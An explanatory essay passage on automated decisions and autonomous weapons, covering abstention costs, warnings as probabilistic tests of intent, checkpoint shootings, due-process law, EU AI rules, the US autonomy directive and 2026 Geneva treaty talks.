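Abstention also requires staff to review the claims the software leaves undecided. Suppose an agency checks a million claims a year and its software abstains on 5% of them. If a caseworker needs half an hour to review each of those, the agency needs 25,000 hours of work, or about 15 full-time employees. A manager who has only five will want the software to abstain less often, even though the claims are no clearer.

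A system that abstains when its probability falls in a middle range will miss the cases its designers never imagined. The film crew with replica rifles might get a score of 0.95. To catch such cases, the designers also need a test for unfamiliar inputs, and that test will make mistakes too.

A weapon without a radio link can't pass a case to anyone, so it can abstain only by holding its fire. This carries little risk if the weapon is circling over a field and can fly home, but it may mean losing a ship and its crew if the object in doubt is a missile fifteen seconds away.

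### Warnings as tests of intent

A guard who can't tell what somebody intends can shout "Stop!" and see how they respond. Their response is a new variable that depends on intent more closely than height or speed does.

Suppose 1,000 people approach a position in circumstances where 20% are hostile, and the guard may fire only if the probability of hostility is above 90%. When he warns them, 95% of the harmless people stop and so do 20% of the attackers. The rest continue:

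| | Attackers | Harmless people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Continue after one warning | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Continue after two independent warnings | 128 | 2 | 98% |

Ignoring one warning isn't enough to justify firing, but ignoring two is. The warning also helps with the people who obey it, because the guard can question them while they stand still at a distance. Of the 800 who stop, 40, or 5%, are attackers.

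The calculation for the second warning assumes that a harmless person who ignored the first is no more likely than other harmless people to ignore the next. That assumption fails for someone who is deaf, panicking or unable to understand the language. Suppose 30 of the 40 harmless people who continued will ignore any number of shouts for these reasons. The other 10 mostly stop at the second warning, which leaves about 30.5 harmless people and 128 attackers. The probability of hostility is then about 81%, barely higher than after one warning and still below the threshold, but a guard who assumed the two responses were independent would put it at 98% and fire.

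Repeating a warning in a different form works better than repeating it more loudly. A deaf man may notice a flashing light, and a driver who speaks another language may understand a picture of a stop sign. Neither will do much to stop a woman running from gunfire. A concrete barrier stops a car whether or not the driver understood the warning, so it protects the guard without requiring him to infer the driver's intent.

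Attackers can learn the procedure too. If 90% of them stop at the first warning to look harmless, only 20 continue, along with the same 40 harmless people. A person who ignores the warning is then twice as likely to be harmless as hostile. A guard using last year's figures would still think that person was 80% likely to be hostile.

### What happened at military checkpoints

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used graduated warnings at checkpoints and around convoys, including signs, lights, lasers and warning shots. The results were much worse than the worked example suggests. In March 2010 *The New York Times* reported that troops in Afghanistan had killed 30 people and wounded 80 in checkpoint and convoy shootings since the previous summer. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces, told his troops that they had "shot an amazing number of people" and that,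 to his knowledge, none had proved to be a threat. If the probability of hostility had been 98% each time, about 108 of those 110 people would have been attackers.

Soldiers may have skipped some of the steps, and many drivers probably never noticed or understood the warnings. But the low base rate of attackers could explain much of the result even if every warning had worked as intended. In the example, attackers are sixteen times as likely as harmless people to ignore a warning (80% against 5%), so each independent warning a driver ignores multiplies the odds of hostility by 16. If only one driver in 10,000 is an attacker, two ignored warnings raise the probability to about 2.5%. Passing 90% would take five, and there isn't time to give that many.

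In one of the best-documented cases, in March 2005, soldiers on the road to Baghdad airport fired on a car and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who had just secured the release of a kidnapped journalist. American investigators found that the soldiers had used a spotlight, a laser and warning shots, and that the car had approached at about 50 miles an hour. Italian investigators disputed the speed and criticised the lack of signs. Even on the American account, the warnings came within seconds of one another. At that speed, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs nearly five seconds and about 70 metres to stop. Three signals within that time amount to one warning, because the driver can't show that he has obeyed the first before the third arrives.

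Better procedures seem to help. The American press reported in June 2006 that, by the military's count, the number of Iraqis killed in these incidents had fallen from roughly one a day to one a week after commanders began to investigate the shootings more systematically and improve warnings and training. The decline may have had other causes, since drivers also learned to keep away from convoys. All these figures cover only people whom soldiers shot, so they don't show how many attackers turned back after a warning.

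An autonomous weapon could give the same warnings and wait longer for an answer, because there is nobody inside it to protect. It would need an accurate base rate for that road and that week, and some way to recognise a driver who is trying to stop. Its designers would also have to test how often harmless people fail to respond to its warnings, including people who are deaf, frightened or foreign.

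### Correcting the decision afterwards

A warning lets a person supply a missing fact before the system acts. Notice and appeal let them supply it afterwards, which helps only if the agency can still undo the harm. A woman whose benefits stop in March can send a payslip in April and get the money back, but by then she may have missed a rent payment.

American courts have considered how long such a person can be expected to wait. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, because people without other income can't support themselves while they argue their case. The court added that written submissions are a poor basis for a decision that depends on whether someone is telling the truth. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold a full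 hearing afterwards. Those benefits didn't depend on financial need, and the decisions rested mostly on doctors' reports.

Under the second case, judges must weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. An automatic finding of fraud does badly on this test. It can ruin a family, it concerns the person's honesty, and checking by phone with an employer costs little.

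Appeals correct fewer mistakes than their success rate suggests. Suppose an agency wrongly accuses 1,000 people, its letters reach 600, half of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed. The agency will correct 240 of its mistakes, and the other 760 people will continue to pay penalties they don't owe, even though most appeals succeeded. To correct more mistakes, the agency has to make sure that people receive the letter and can answer it, and it must not treat silence as an admission of guilt.

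None of this helps a person who has been shot dead, because he can no longer supply the fact that would have saved him. An inquiry may still lead to compensation for his family and a correction to the profile.

### European limits on prediction and automatic decisions

The European Union has turned some of these conditions into law for civilian systems. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits using AI to assess or predict someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples of such characteristics include nationality, number of children and level of debt. According to the preamble, people should be judged on what they have actually done.

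The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A police force may therefore use software to compare a suspect's phone records with a robbery that witnesses have described, but not to predict which residents of a district are likely to become robbers because of their debts and family size. The exception relies on the kind of fact that helped the good bail judges, one that is specific and that another person can check.

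The word "solely" leaves room for argument, since a developer could add one fact about conduct to a hundred characteristics and claim that the ban no longer applies. The Act also doesn't cover simple systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Dutch rule that inferred intent from a debt of more than €3,000 could fall outside the ban, even though it relied on one of the characteristics that the preamble warns against.

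Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It applies whether or not the system uses AI. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

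A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities have said the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a nominal human decision at the end doesn't necessarily protect the agency.

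The AI Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR doesn't apply to national security, so neither law regulates weapons. A European benefits claimant therefore has a clearer right to a human decision than a person whom an autonomous weapon might target, who is protected only by the law of war and any policy the weapon's owner has adopted.

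### The American directive

The most detailed public policy of this kind, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", so a human doesn't have to approve each target.

The directive also sets more concrete requirements. Developers have to test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, which addresses part of the problem of deception. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further input, which is a form of abstention. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast attacks can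 skip this review, but only if they select equipment as targets. The directive doesn't prohibit weapons that select people, but they need the review.

This policy may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid update. He was worried about any revision that shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

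An update could also widen the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets may be what selects them. It proposes treating this software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The paper argues that the United States should build these systems faster, but its definition would also help people who want to restrain them. A state that regulated only the munition could leave the judgement about a person to unreviewed software.

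### What the experts agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate the elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the next week, records the presentation by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The agreed elements describe these weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, and cover human control, testing and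 responsibility.

According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair understood the description to cover weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. He distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers themselves have identified and a category of targets within which the weapon determines what to attack. A weapon that works from a category remains within the description, and a target profile defines such a category.

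The group also had to agree on wording about human control. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It proposed limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks. It also proposed that weapons should not be able to significantly change their own mission parameters, for example by learning during an operation, and that people should be able to deactivate them in time.

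The wording then changed to "control and human judgment". In another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate says they preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one, because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, someone could have argued that an automatic controller was enough. The new phrase, as Greece quoted it, no longer mentions context.

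Neither phrase specifies how much the human has to know. An officer who approves a target profile in the morning exercises some judgement over a strike that evening, but none about the person it hits. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that demands for control already go too far for military use. They compare the human's role to that of a commander who sets the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to act. But a commander trusts a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant will notice when the situation no longer fits the orders, and a weapon with a fixed profile may not. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that several of the principles behind this kind of command apply to machines only in some contexts.

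The ICRC wants a firmer limit and proposed an additional paragraph prohibiting any weapon that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The first part closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second would cover a drone that searches for a human outline or for a man holding a rifle.

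Besides the risk to civilians and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC warns that police might use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It also warns that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. These concerns would remain even if the weapons could classify people quite accurately, since a kidnapper, for example, could still choose whom to target.

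The ban would prevent the errors that worry critics most, but it could also lead to more deaths if Ronald Arkin is right that a machine without fear could spare more people than a soldier would. The ICRC's text also leaves difficult cases. The target profile of a munition that detects engine heat doesn't represent a person, but there is usually a driver next to the engine. The restriction to military objectives by nature would at least rule out aiming it at civilian vehicles that soldiers are using. The draft the group circulated in July contained neither the ban nor the restriction.

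### Why states disagree about a treaty

At the September meeting, nobody who wanted a treaty claimed that autonomous weapons were outside the law, and nobody who resisted one claimed that states could use them as they liked. They differed over whether existing law needed additions:

| State | Next step it wanted | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol | Separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and further discussion without a clear aim won't resolve the open issues |
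| South Africa | A negotiating mandate under the CCW | More than a decade of talks has brought states much closer to a common understanding |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly with non-binding parts | Another round of discussions would not match the urgency or the progress so far |
| United States | Probably several more years of work, with more meetings | States still have to clarify how existing law applies and when to review modified weapons |
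| Russia | A new mandate for discussion | Existing law applies fully, and the weapons could reduce harm in war |
| Türkiye | A non-binding framework | References to human control should not create standards beyond existing law |

Austria's concern about national interpretations is partly practical, because a soldier who wants to surrender needs to know which gesture the enemy's weapon will recognize and whether a person is watching.

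Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and said that states should choose their own methods of control. He claimed that the weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, but he gave no evidence. That claim might prove true of some weapons in some places, but it doesn't show that the same state should design the weapon, choose the method of control and judge whether it is good enough.

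In this statement, the American delegate argued that the experts had run out of time on difficult questions and proposed specialist subgroups and exchanges about national practice, but didn't reject a treaty. Somebody has to decide when a state must review a modified weapon again, because a classifier that engineers retrain after a legal review may treat the same man differently the next day. France also listed this among the unsettled issues, but was willing to negotiate an instrument while experts worked on it. Unfinished technical work is therefore more a reason to extend negotiations than to avoid them.

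Türkiye's objection is more fundamental. On the day the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Türkiye agreed to the text on the understanding that it didn't require constant direct human control, and that a weapon could perform autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised beforehand. Türkiye also wanted to protect research and industry, and refused any duty to share source code or training data.

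Türkiye also pointed out that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the rules discussed earlier on surrender and on people who may be civilians. The United States has not ratified it either. Customary law binds both countries to some of the protocol's duties, but states disagree about which ones. The claim that existing law is enough can therefore mean different things for Türkiye and Austria.

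The dispute resembles the choice between rules and standards. "Comply with the law of war" is a standard, which each state applies to its own weapons once they exist. "No target profiles that represent persons" is a rule, which states would have to accept before they knew what the weapons could do. A government that expects to build good weapons has a reason to prefer the standard, while one that expects them to be used against its citizens has a reason to prefer the rule.

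### Two more years

Support for negotiations grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition asked the CCW's Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November, for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They blamed years of stalemate largely on states using the consensus rule to block progress.

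The conference ended early on 21 November without such a mandate. According to Anews, it asked the experts to keep developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to recommend its legal form in 2028. A binding protocol remains possible. The campaign coalition counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty at the conference, while the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision "a significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

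The CCW's consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so a few states could again block a treaty that most others want. Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the CCW in the 1990s for a similar reason and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Negotiators who leave the CCW may get the ban on target profiles that represent persons, but the states most likely to build the weapons might not sign.
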